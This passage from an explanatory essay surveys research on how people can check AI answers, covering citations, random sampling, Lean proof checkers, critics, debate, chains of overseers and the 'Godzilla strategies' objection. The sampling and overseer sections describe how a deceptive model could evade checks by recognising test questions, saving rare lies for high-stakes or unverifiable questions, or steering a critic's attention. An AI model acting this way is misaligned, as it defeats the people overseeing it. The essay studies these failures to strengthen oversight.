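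A search tool also selects which pages to return before the model reads anything. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines 171,264 conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Each platform's search tool favoured particular websites. Some claims in the answers came from search results that the model did not cite. Others matched no search result, and these were often inaccurate. An owner who opened every citation would still leave both kinds of claim unchecked.

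Users also cannot assume that a model has searched. Given the same 1,000 questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 searched the web to answer 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 83%. Searching made GPT's answers more factually accurate but Claude's slightly less so.

### How often people open the sources

Few people click on the sources cited in AI search summaries. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary at the top of the page. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to these pages. They were also less likely to click on an ordinary search result (8% of visits, compared with 15% on pages without a summary) and more likely to stop browsing altogether (26%, compared with 16%).

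Many of these searches probably needed no checking, since someone who looks up a film's length, for example, has little reason to verify it. The records also cannot establish that the summaries caused the difference, although it persisted when the researchers controlled for the wording of the search and individual habits.

People report far more checking than this. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), about a third of those who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked the links. If that were accurate, the rate in browsing records should be well above 1%. In the institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which covered 27 markets, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and close to half of those users (4% of all respondents) said they always or often clicked through to the original news source. Chatbot users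 were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify something.

People also open few sources when they are asked to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 students assess answers from nine AI systems. For any one system, the students clicked on at most about 12% of the references, yet their average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. With so few participants, this is only suggestive.

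The habit of not checking might also spread from person to person. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates users who check less when they see others accept AI answers unchecked. Overreliance rose across the simulated population. This shows what could happen if people influence each other this way, but it isn't evidence that they do, because Biswas built that influence into the model.

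### Evidence and explanations

People use evidence more readily when it is easy to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI system's verdict and a percentage for its certainty. Participants could open two documents behind the verdict with one click, in the same window. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. Each person had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or call for more research.

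Participants in all three groups rated the documents as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right. Those who had an explanation used the documents less, but turned to them when the explanation seemed weak. People who trusted the system more relied more on its explanations and less on the documents. This is a problem for oversight, because the people most likely to accept a wrong answer also look least at the evidence against it.

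The time limit matters to these results. In a pilot without one, people read the documents so closely that they largely ignored the AI's verdict. The researchers then added the limit and changed the question so that participants would pay attention to the AI. An owner with plenty of time might behave more like the people in the pilot.

Other research favours sources over explanations. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people respond to wrong AI answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies. Explanations alone could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. General warnings that AI makes mistakes had weak and mixed effects, while descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising. For the owner,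 "this model often applies housing law to shops" would be a more useful warning than "this model can make mistakes".

Sources may affect people who never open them. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which answers with sources led to less overreliance, although participants clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. They suggest that the names of reputable sources may explain much of the reduction. The researchers in that experiment had chosen accurate sources. A reputable name beside a claim that the source does not support could increase overreliance.

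### Twenty minutes of research

Opening sources helps only if the reader can find what is wrong with the answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this most thoroughly, in *Confirmation Bias*. Over several weeks, they gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 two-choice questions each, covering contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban.

For every question, participants first estimated the probability that each answer was right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, an older model, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". After revising their estimates, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI, then gave a final estimate. GPT-4 also gave half of the participants six questions to research that might help them test its answer.

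The guidance gave no advantage. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone was right on 75% of the questions. Each participant did about 16 hours of research in total and would have done just as well by accepting every answer. Among the 67 people in the first round, those with guidance scored slightly lower than those without, but this did not happen again in the second round.

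Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so the research helped them somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Participants' accounts suggest that confidence rose because they took finding no contradiction as confirmation. One person concluded on this basis that the AI must be right and considered giving its answer a probability of 100%.

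A failed search for errors justifies much less confidence than that. Suppose 75% of a model's answers are right, and 20 minutes of research reveals a contradiction in 30% of the wrong ones and in none of the right ones. If the research finds nothing, the probability that the answer is right rises to

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 81%.

If the search had a 90% chance of exposing a wrong answer, finding no error would raise the probability that the answer is right to 97%. The owner should therefore ask how likely the search was to find an error if there was one. An hour of reading articles about landlords and repairs will mostly turn up pages about homes, which will seem to support the lease answer.

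The guidance could have led participants to better searches, but much of it was poor. A model that has misunderstood a question will struggle to suggest ways to discover the misunderstanding. For each of the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, an expert judged which of its six suggestions would probably help a layperson find the right answer. On average, only 39% of all suggestions and 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority met that standard. Many of the useful suggestions would also have taken a long time to research properly.

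Recchia and colleagues do not conclude that all such help is useless. They tested laypeople on specialist subjects, with an older model and simple guidance, and participants always saw the AI's answer before they began researching. Someone who looked up the statute before seeing an answer might search more impartially, but the experiment did not test this.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

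An earlier experiment had seemed more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues let people question an unreliable model before answering difficult questions. People with the model did better than the model alone or people alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model and asking it for specific information had helped.

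Recchia and colleagues examined the transcripts and offer a simpler explanation for part of the result. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. On exam-style questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest when people sent none.

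Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, which gives a score of 40% + 0.25 × 60% = 55%. A model is right on 70% of the questions, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest, the pair scores 40% + 0.7 × 60% = 82%. This is well above either score alone, even though the person detected none of the model's errors on the questions they couldn't answer themselves.

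The strategy doesn't protect the person on the questions where they most need it. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, the pair scores 97%, and every remaining error is on a question the person cannot judge. As models answer harder questions, people already know the answers to a smaller share of them, and the strategy turns into simply deferring to the model.

The transcripts do not prove that people behaved this way, because hard questions could have led both to longer conversations and to more wrong answers. The experiment also included questions about long stories that participants had no time to read in full, where prior knowledge could not help. On these questions, conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy, and people may have gained from questioning the model.

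In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who could question it were right 69% of the time. When people also read the model's arguments for both possible answers, they were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's score. The researchers recommend comparing any form of oversight with simply accepting the model's answer, because a method that does no better than that adds work without improving safety.

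### Verifying a random sample

When checking every answer is too expensive, the questioner can check a few and draw conclusions about the rest. The 2012 paper on Oracle AI proposes verifying a random subset of an oracle's answers. A tenants' association, for example, could collect the answers a model gives its members, draw 1,000 at random and pay lawyers to determine whether each is right.

Suppose the lawyers find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this equal to 5% gives

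(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003.

If the error rate were above about 0.3%, a sample with no errors would have less than a 5% chance of occurring, so the association can be 95% confident that the rate is lower. The lawyers don't need to understand how the model works or be skilled at spotting persuasive but unsound arguments, because the calculation uses only their verdicts. But it assumes those verdicts are right. If the lawyers overlook half of the model's errors, the upper limit on the error rate doubles to about 0.6%.

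An answerer that lies very rarely will usually pass the test. If it lies once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of containing no lies. The association would need to verify about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of catching one. Rare lies can still do great harm if the answerer saves them for the highest-stakes questions.

Honest mistakes can also be concentrated in one type of question. Suppose one question in 1,000 concerns repairs to a shop, and the model gets all of these wrong. The sample has a 37% chance of including none of them. Even if one does appear, the association will conclude that the model is right about 99.9% of the time, which is true on average but very misleading for the shop owner. A sample of shop leases alone would expose the problem, but somebody would first have to suspect that the model did worse on them.

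Sampling works only if the model cannot tell which answers people will check. If it can recognise test questions, it can answer them truthfully, lie everywhere else and pass a test of any size. Questions copied from a law exam are easy to recognise as tests. It is safer to let the model answer real questions first and draw the sample afterwards, so that no question reveals whether its answer will be checked.

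That precaution fails if some kinds of question never get checked. No lawyer can say with certainty how a court would rule on a clause that no court has considered, so the association may leave such questions out of its sample. An answerer that knows this can lie about unsettled law without risk, and a clean sample provides no evidence about those answers.

Sampling may also deter the answerer from lying if it does not know which answers will be checked. Suppose people check 2% of answers, so a lie has a 98% chance of succeeding. An answerer that weighs gains against losses will be deterred only if it would lose more than 49 times as much from exposure as it would gain from a successful lie. The loss could be that large if the owners withdrew the system after one proven lie. Penalties cannot deter errors the model makes in good faith.

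### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics and parts of software, a questioner can verify an individual answer with near certainty. Lean, a widely used programming language and proof checker, requires the claim to be stated in a formal language in which every term has an exact definition. The prover then writes a proof in the same language, usually with short commands that Lean expands into a full chain of elementary steps. A small core program called the *kernel* checks each step and accepts it only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps by one of a fixed list of rules.

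Suppose we want to prove that the difference between two even numbers is even, where a number is even if it equals 2 times a whole number. Call the numbers 2j and 2k. The proof has to supply a whole number whose double is 2j − 2k. j − k works, because 2j − 2k = 2(j − k). If the prover makes a sign error and offers j + k, no rule turns 2j − 2k into 2(j + k), and the kernel rejects the proof.

A proof assistant's kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whether it comes from a student, a random search or a model that surpasses every living mathematician, so eloquence and reputation don't affect the result. A more capable prover can prove more true statements, but it cannot get a false one approved unless there is a flaw in the kernel or the axioms.

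A prover can still add its own axiom, which may assume what it was supposed to prove, or leave a placeholder for a missing step. Lean can list everything a proof assumes, so a reader who knows to ask for the list can find both.

The harder problem is checking that the formal statement matches what the questioner meant. Suppose someone asks for a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, such as 11 and 13. A model writes the formal statement as "for every number N, there are primes p and q above N that differ by at most 2". This allows p and q to be the same prime, so the statement is equivalent to there being infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved more than 2,000 years ago. The kernel will correctly accept a proof of it, but because the statement looks close to the request, the questioner may believe that the model has proved something much harder.

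Definitions can mislead in the same way. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, 3 − 5 equals 0. A formula may therefore mean something different in Lean from what a mathematician would expect. Whoever checks the statement needs to understand it and the definitions behind it, but not the proof, which may be thousands of times longer.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) by the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics.

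For those roughly 325 papers, a reader can run the checker and concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the text. For the other nearly 400, a person needs to follow the argument or another AI system needs to look for mistakes. A kernel rejects errors such as a wrong sign in the middle of an argument, but it could accept a wrong sign in the statement if the altered statement happened to be true.

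A proof checker cannot settle the lease question because nobody can fully express "this clause is enforceable" as a formal statement. Enforceability depends on what the statute's words mean, how courts have read them and how a judge would apply them to this lease. Lawyers can turn parts of a statute into formal rules, and a program can confirm that a conclusion follows from them, but it cannot confirm that those rules state the law correctly.

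Suppose the owner's model wrote such a set of rules and defined a tenant as anyone who pays rent for a building. It could then give a valid formal proof that the repair clause is unenforceable. The kernel would accept every step, but the mistake about shops would be in the definition, where only someone who had read the statute would notice it.

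## Whether the gap stays constant as both sides improve

A proof checker is equally reliable however capable the prover is, but it cannot interpret a lease. For most questions, the shop owner must rely on checking aids that are themselves AI models. A simple argument suggests that these aids are enough. They come from the same technology as answerers, so they improve at the same rate, and a questioner who always uses the latest aid keeps pace. On this view, an owner who has an even chance of catching a false answer today will still have one against next year's stronger model.

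The premise about technology is largely true. A critic or a debater is usually an ordinary model with different instructions, and OpenAI's code reviewer uses the same underlying model as Codex, whose code it reviews. A company that trains a better answerer therefore also gets a better critic. But the owner keeps pace only if the critic's skill at finding errors grows as fast as the answerer's skill at hiding them. The owner must also have access to that critic and be able to act on what it finds.

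### General ability and skill at one task

Engels and colleagues measured how the two skills grow, using their games in which a Houdini tries to slip something past a Guard. They fitted Elo ratings to the results. Under these ratings, the Guard's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the Houdini's rating, H, and its own, G. It is 50% when the ratings are equal and 24% when the Guard is 200 points behind.

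These ratings describe skill at one game. To measure general ability, the researchers used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat at low general ratings, rise with the rating in the middle range, and level off at high ratings.

One test used a counting game in which players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running total, and the first to reach 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because the opponent must then move to a number from 17 to 20, which leaves 21 within reach. The weakest models all played equally badly. Above that level, stronger models played steadily better, until they had worked out the winning strategy and could not improve further.

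On the rising part of the curve, what matters is how steep each player's line is. Let m_H and m_G be the points of task skill that the Houdini and the Guard gain for each point of general ability. If both gain Δ general points, the difference H − G changes by

(m_H − m_G) × Δ.

Suppose a checker and an answerer start out even and both gain 400 points of general skill. If each general point adds 1 point to the checker's skill at the task and 1.5 to the answerer's, the answerer ends up 200 points ahead, and the checker's chance of catching a false answer falls from 50% to 24%. If each general point adds only 0.5 to the answerer's task skill, the checker ends up 200 points ahead, and its chance rises to 76%.

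| Answerer's gain in task skill per general point (checker gains 1) | Checker's chance at the start | After both gain 400 general points | After both gain 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 76% | 91% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 24% | 9% |

The two sides have equal general ability throughout the table, yet the checker's chance ends up anywhere from 9% to 91%. A ceiling on the checker's improvement can have the same effect as a shallow line. If both lines have a slope of 1 but the checker stops improving after the first 200 points, its chance after 400 points is again 24%.

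Debate showed the pattern that favours the questioner. On questions about common misconceptions, the judge's rating rose with general ability, while the debaters' rating stayed flat, so more capable debaters were no harder to judge. Engels and colleagues had expected the debaters' rating to stay flat because the debaters work against each other. Two more sets of questions gave similar results, but on a set of yes/no questions both ratings were mostly flat, so more capable judges did little better. Each set had only 20 questions.

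In Backdoor Code, another of the four games, the Houdini's line was steeper, so equal progress helped the side with something to hide. Which side benefits from progress therefore depends on the task, and the claim that checkers keep pace cannot hold for every task. The models were all from early 2025 or earlier, and their general ratings spanned only 274 points. Today's models are far stronger, and either side's line may have flattened since.

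### Stronger answerers make subtler mistakes

An answerer can become harder to check as it improves, even if it isn't trying to mislead anyone. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then had each model judge all the solutions without an answer key. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a small Llama model but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much better problem solver. Nearly all the checkers rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions when the solver was stronger, in all three subjects.

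Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other visible mistakes, while strong ones tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. The lease answer is wrong in this way, because it overlooks the limit to homes and everything after that follows sensibly.

A stronger answerer's lower error rate can offset this. Suppose a weak answerer is wrong on 40 questions in 100 and a strong one on 15. With the rejection rates above, the checker lets through about 13 wrong answers from the weak model and 12 from the strong one. The questioner is hardly better off, even though the strong answerer is far more accurate. If the strong model were misleading people on purpose, its greater ability would not lead it to give fewer wrong answers, so nothing would offset the low rejection rate.

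Zhou and colleagues found that better checkers helped least where help was most needed, on hard problems and with strong answerers. On problems of medium difficulty, a model's accuracy as a checker rose steadily with its own ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems it levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would score 50%, and on hard problems in the other two subjects it barely rose. When the answerer was strong, GPT-4o was little more useful as a checker than a model small enough to run on a laptop. Problems that were hard for these models may be of medium difficulty for a current checker, so the plateau probably moves as models improve, but people also start asking harder questions.

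*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports more hopeful results. Three leading models each checked their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step. They consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when solving, which suggests that a checker need not be as powerful as the answerer. However, a checker that approved every step would score exactly the same as the solver, so the result shows that the models catch some of their errors but not that they catch most of them.

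Elasky and colleagues recall that in OpenAI's early experiments on critiques, larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. An answerer and a critic built from the same model may therefore stay roughly level, though the technology does not guarantee this.

### Chains of overseers

A gap too wide to cross at once might be crossed in small steps. A trusted weak model checks a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes the trusted checker for the next, and so on up to the model whose answers people want to use. Engels and colleagues estimated how often such a chain would succeed when the final model is 400 general points above the first checker, using the best number of steps for each game. The rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The rates generally fell further as the final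 model became stronger.

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. A Guard acting at random would almost never win the other games, so their lower rates reflect more skill than they seem to.

A chain works only if every check succeeds, because a bad model that passes its check goes on to check the next one. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Ten checks that each succeed 95% of the time will all succeed only about 60% of the time. Smaller steps make each check easier but add more checks, and whether they raise the overall chance of success depends on the game.

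Suppose the total gap is 400 general points and both sides gain one point of task skill per general point. In one game, a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability are evenly matched, while in the other the Guard has a built-in 400-point advantage.

| Steps in the chain | Success in the even game | Success in the game that favours the Guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

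In the game where the two sides are even, each step added to the chain makes the result worse. In the game where checkers start with an advantage, two steps are better than one, but four are worse than two. A chain can therefore extend checkers' existing advantage but not create one.

Risk also builds up when people repeat the process. If one failure is permanent and each round carries a 5% risk, a failure within 14 rounds is more likely than not. Similarly, even if the gap stays constant, a questioner who accepts a false answer to one important question in twenty will probably have accepted at least one after 14 such questions.

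Engels and colleagues acknowledge several limits to these estimates. They tested only single checks and calculated the results for chains by treating the steps as independent, whereas real errors might compound or cancel out. The Houdinis misbehaved because a prompt told them to, and a model trained to deceive might do it better. The experiment also did not allow for debaters working together against the judge. Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect what people like rather than what models can do. A gap of 400 points is wider than the range of models in the study, so the rates depend on extending the fitted lines well beyond the data.

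A chain of judges can also lose evidence. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) considers a chain in which each judge sees only the text that the previous one passes on. It proves that later judges never have more information than earlier ones, so adding judges cannot reveal a fabrication that can't be detected from the text. This matters less when the error is in the text and a judge only has to notice it. But if the first judge sees only the lease answer's quotation from the statute, no later judge will learn about the definition of "tenant" unless one of them opens the statute.

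### Which aids a questioner can get

Even if checkers and answerers improved at the same rate, the owner would benefit only from checkers that are for sale. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People at the companies and elsewhere in the field were debating whether to start keeping the strongest models only for internal use.

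This makes little difference to an owner who asks a public model about the lease, because another public model of similar strength can check the answer. It matters when the answer comes from someone with a stronger model than the questioner has. Outside mathematicians were in this position in October 2026, when OpenAI published manuscripts by an unreleased model and they had only weaker models to help them look for mistakes. The owner would be in the same position if the landlord's law firm had early access to an unreleased model.

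Such head starts already exist. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026), about 150 organisations received a preview of Anthropic's Mythos in April, and the public version, Fable, followed in June. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two current versions share the same underlying model, but the public one adds safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. These should not affect a question about a lease, but they could stop a member of the public from checking a claim about a software flaw or a virus.

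The delay could grow. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, so that safety measures could catch up. The pause may well be the safer course, but if internal models keep improving during it, outsiders who have to judge their output will fall further behind.

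Cost is a bigger obstacle to checking answers to complicated questions than to simple ones. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes, where a token is a word or part of one. If the statute and the main court decisions come to 100,000 tokens and the critique to 5,000, checking the lease answer costs $1. The 300-step plan for reopening the shop has 44,850 pairs of steps that might conflict. Checking them all, at 2,000 tokens read and 500 written per pair, costs about $1,600.

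The landlord may bear the same expense more easily. A company with 500 identical leases can pay for one thorough analysis and use it against every tenant, while each tenant has to pay for a separate check.

### When both parties have AI agents

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how weaker AI models fare when they bargain with stronger ones. AI agents negotiated the prices of real products, from electronics to houses. The buyer's agent had a budget, and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale price. When a weaker model bought from DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers in the study, it paid 1% to 2% more than a second copy of DeepSeek-R1 did. When a weaker model sold to DeepSeek-R1, it took in 7% to 14% less than the second copy did.

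Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 when GPT-3.5 was the seller. The same difference in ability therefore cost sellers several times as much as buyers. As in the games of Engels and colleagues, how much general ability helps depends on the role. Within one family of six models, larger ones bargained better in both roles.

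People represented by the weaker model may not notice their disadvantage. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees without consulting them during the negotiations. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by the small Haiku 4.5 or by Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. On average, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

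Participants then saw the results of all four runs, without knowing which models had represented them. On a scale where 4 means fair to both parties, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results. Telling an agent to bargain hard did not significantly change prices, so users could not make up for a weaker model that way.

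This was a friendly market among colleagues, and a secondhand bike has no correct price to look up. But the finding is directly relevant to checking aids. An owner whose critic is too weak for the answerer will see a confident critique and probably won't realize that a better critic would have found more.

Buying a leading model does not ensure an even match either. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) paired the flagship models of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in supply-chain negotiations and found strikingly lopsided results. A model's share of the gains depended on its opponent, so its results against copies of itself did not predict its results against a rival. Likewise, the owner cannot assume that a critic will catch one answerer's mistakes because it has a good general reputation or succeeded against a different answerer.

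These studies are indirect evidence because they measure pressure over prices rather than the detection of falsehoods. They do show that differences in ability between two AI agents lead to losses for the people the agents represent.

### The part that a person still has to do

Even with the best AI critic, the owner must still read its objection, decide whether it is right and choose whether to pay the landlord. Models improve every few months, but the owner does not gain reading speed, legal knowledge or free evenings at that rate.

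The amount of AI output can overwhelm human reviewers before its difficulty does. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that this is happening at AI companies, where models write most of the new code. They quote an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code anymore. They also found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had grown while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. They know of no frontier company that uses methods such as debate to oversee models in production, though OpenAI's code reviewer uses critique, a simpler method.

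*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes the problem as a difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. Better tools let people provide more oversight. But automation can also increase the amount needed, and organisations may skip checks they could perform, whether because of cost or neglect. If a person can test only six objections in an evening, an AI critic that raises sixty helps only if it puts the important ones first.

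People's own skills may decline. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who used AI while learning a new software library understood the library less well, and were worse at reading and debugging code, than those who didn't. There is also no good evidence that people learn to judge better from the aids themselves. Carro and colleagues had some participants read a debate about one claim and then judge a different claim on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

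A better procedure can make up for some of a judge's weakness. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge in their mathematics training, letting the first model reply to its critic brought the trained model's accuracy almost back to the level reached with a normal judge and a critique alone. That judge was also a model, however, so the result does not account for the fatigue a human judge might feel from the reading.

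The aids differ greatly in what they leave for the person to do.

| Aid | What the person still has to do | How this changes as answerers improve |
|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | Choose between two answers that differ | Harder, because both arguments become more sophisticated |
| Critique | Test the objection | No harder if it points to a sentence or an example; otherwise harder |
| Debate | Rule on the last disputed point | No harder if the dispute ends in something the person can look up |
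| Source checking | Compare the claim with the passage and look for omissions | Comparing stays easy, but omissions become harder to spot |
| Random sample | Have experts verify each answer drawn | Harder, as answers go beyond what the experts know |
| Proof checker | Confirm that the formal statement says what was meant | No harder for a longer proof, but harder for a more complex statement |

The human step stays small when the aid reduces a long argument to a test whose result does not depend on how persuasive the answerer is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a procedure in which a user questions a single model and accepts its answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on the chance that a false claim gets through. If that limit is one half and the checks are independent, a false claim passes ten of them less than once in a thousand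 attempts. The user does not have to weigh the model's reasoning, so a more eloquent model has no advantage. In the terms of Engels and colleagues, such checks flatten the answerer's line instead of steepening the checker's. It is hard to find checks with a reliable limit for a question such as whether a court would enforce a clause.

Where no such test exists, the alternative is to make sure people still understand what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues propose requiring AI developers to regularly explain parts of their work to independent auditors, without AI help, and to stop building on any part that nobody can explain. If people fail to understand a quarter of the work, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of exposing at least one failure, but if the share is 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. Before refusing to pay for the roof, the owner can try a modest version of this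 by closing the chat and explaining aloud which sentence of the statute protects a shop.

The owner will need the same few minutes to read the definition of "tenant" next year, however capable the answerer becomes. But a more capable answerer will probably not make a mistake that the owner can catch by reading one definition. It is more likely to get wrong how several court decisions fit together, and on that question even an excellent critic can only give the owner another argument to judge.

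## Whether checking aids only move trust to another AI

If the shop owner can judge a critic's argument no better than the original answer, using a critic may only change which machine the owner believes. The objection has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The questioner cannot judge the answer.
2. The questioner cannot judge the checking aid's verdict either.
3. A questioner who accepts the answer because the aid approved it is therefore trusting the aid.
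4. The aid is also an AI system, and it needs checking as much as the answerer does.
5. So trust has moved from one AI to another, and the questioner needs as much of it as before.

The owner could ask a third model to check the critic, but the same argument would apply to the third model.

The objection is older than the current aids. In their 2012 paper on Oracle AI, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom remarked that a separate AI to interpret the oracle's answers adds no security, because people who can't tell whether the oracle is honest can't tell whether the interpreter is either. They also remarked that smarter precautions are easier to exploit, since an argument might persuade a human guard but can't open a locked door.

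The best-known version comes from *Godzilla Strategies* (2022), by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. He borrowed a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who had said that using software to correct faulty hardware is like asking Godzilla to defend Tokyo against Mega-Godzilla. Wentworth applies the joke to plans in which one AI oversees another, two AIs debate, or a partly trusted AI helps to design its successor.

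Wentworth mainly objects that people cannot recover when such a plan goes wrong. They use an AI overseer because they can't spot the problems themselves, so if the overseer misses one, nobody else will notice it. Researchers can prepare for every failure they have thought of, but Wentworth is confident that something else will go wrong. He therefore thinks a mayor of Tokyo should reject the researchers' plan even if the mayor can find no flaw in it.

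If the critic misses the error in the lease answer, a court will eventually expose it and the shop owner will lose a lawsuit. That is a smaller danger than the one Wentworth is concerned with, which comes from systems powerful enough to do damage that nobody can undo.

### Claims the owner can test

The second premise is false whenever an aid gives the owner a claim they can check themselves, rather than one they must take on trust. If a critic says that section 2 of the statute covers only dwellings, the owner can read section 2 and check, even if the critic is careless or dishonest.

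Wentworth accepts something close to this. Replying to a commenter who proposed using AI to inspect other AI systems, Wentworth said that having one opaque model report on another has the usual weakness that nobody notices when it fails. But if AI systems serve as research assistants and a person does the judging, Wentworth said, the plan has other problems but is basically not a Godzilla strategy. An owner who reads section 2 is using the critic as a research assistant, unlike one who withholds payment on the critic's word alone.

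The owner still has to trust the critic's choice of what to point out. A dishonest critic could direct the owner to a true but unimportant sentence and leave out the decisive one.

### Aids that are simpler than the answerer

Under the fourth premise, the aid is no easier to trust than the answerer. Several people with engineering experience replied to Wentworth that computing has many counterexamples. The commenter localdeity worked for a company whose storage products use extra data to detect and repair hardware errors, and described a science of building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Another commenter pointed out that engineers often use a short, readable program to check a plan produced by a program too complicated to follow. They may also use a tiny processor whose only power is to switch off a much larger system. A proof checker is similarly simple.

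localdeity suggested limiting an AI overseer to one decision, whether to shut the other system down. Such an overseer could do little harm itself, so if it failed, people would be no worse off than without it. The shop owner's equivalent would be a model that may only mark passages of the statute for the owner to read. It could mark the wrong ones, but it could not argue the owner into a false conclusion.

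Wentworth replied that storage engineers have information theory, which lets them calculate exactly how many errors a given code can detect and repair. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. If people had tools that reliably revealed what a model was doing, those tools would provide the safety and the second AI would add little. Wentworth also noted that another safeguard lowers the risk only if it cannot make failure more likely.

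A checking aid can make failure more likely by replacing the owner's checking. Suppose ten of a model's answers are wrong, and an owner who reads the sources would catch four. A critic catches only three, but the owner stops reading the sources whenever the critic flags nothing. The owner now accepts seven wrong answers instead of six. localdeity acknowledged a similar risk, that people might overestimate an overseer's protection and become more reckless.

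Another commenter argued that engineering for reliability assumes failures are mostly random, while an AI that misleads on purpose is more like an attacker. Suppose a file contains the numbers 3, 5 and 9, along with their sum, 17, as a check. If a fault changes the 5 to a 6, the numbers add up to 18 and the computer detects the error. But a person who makes the same change deliberately can also change the stored sum to 18. Similarly, a critic may catch many of an answerer's honest mistakes but few of the falsehoods designed to get past it.

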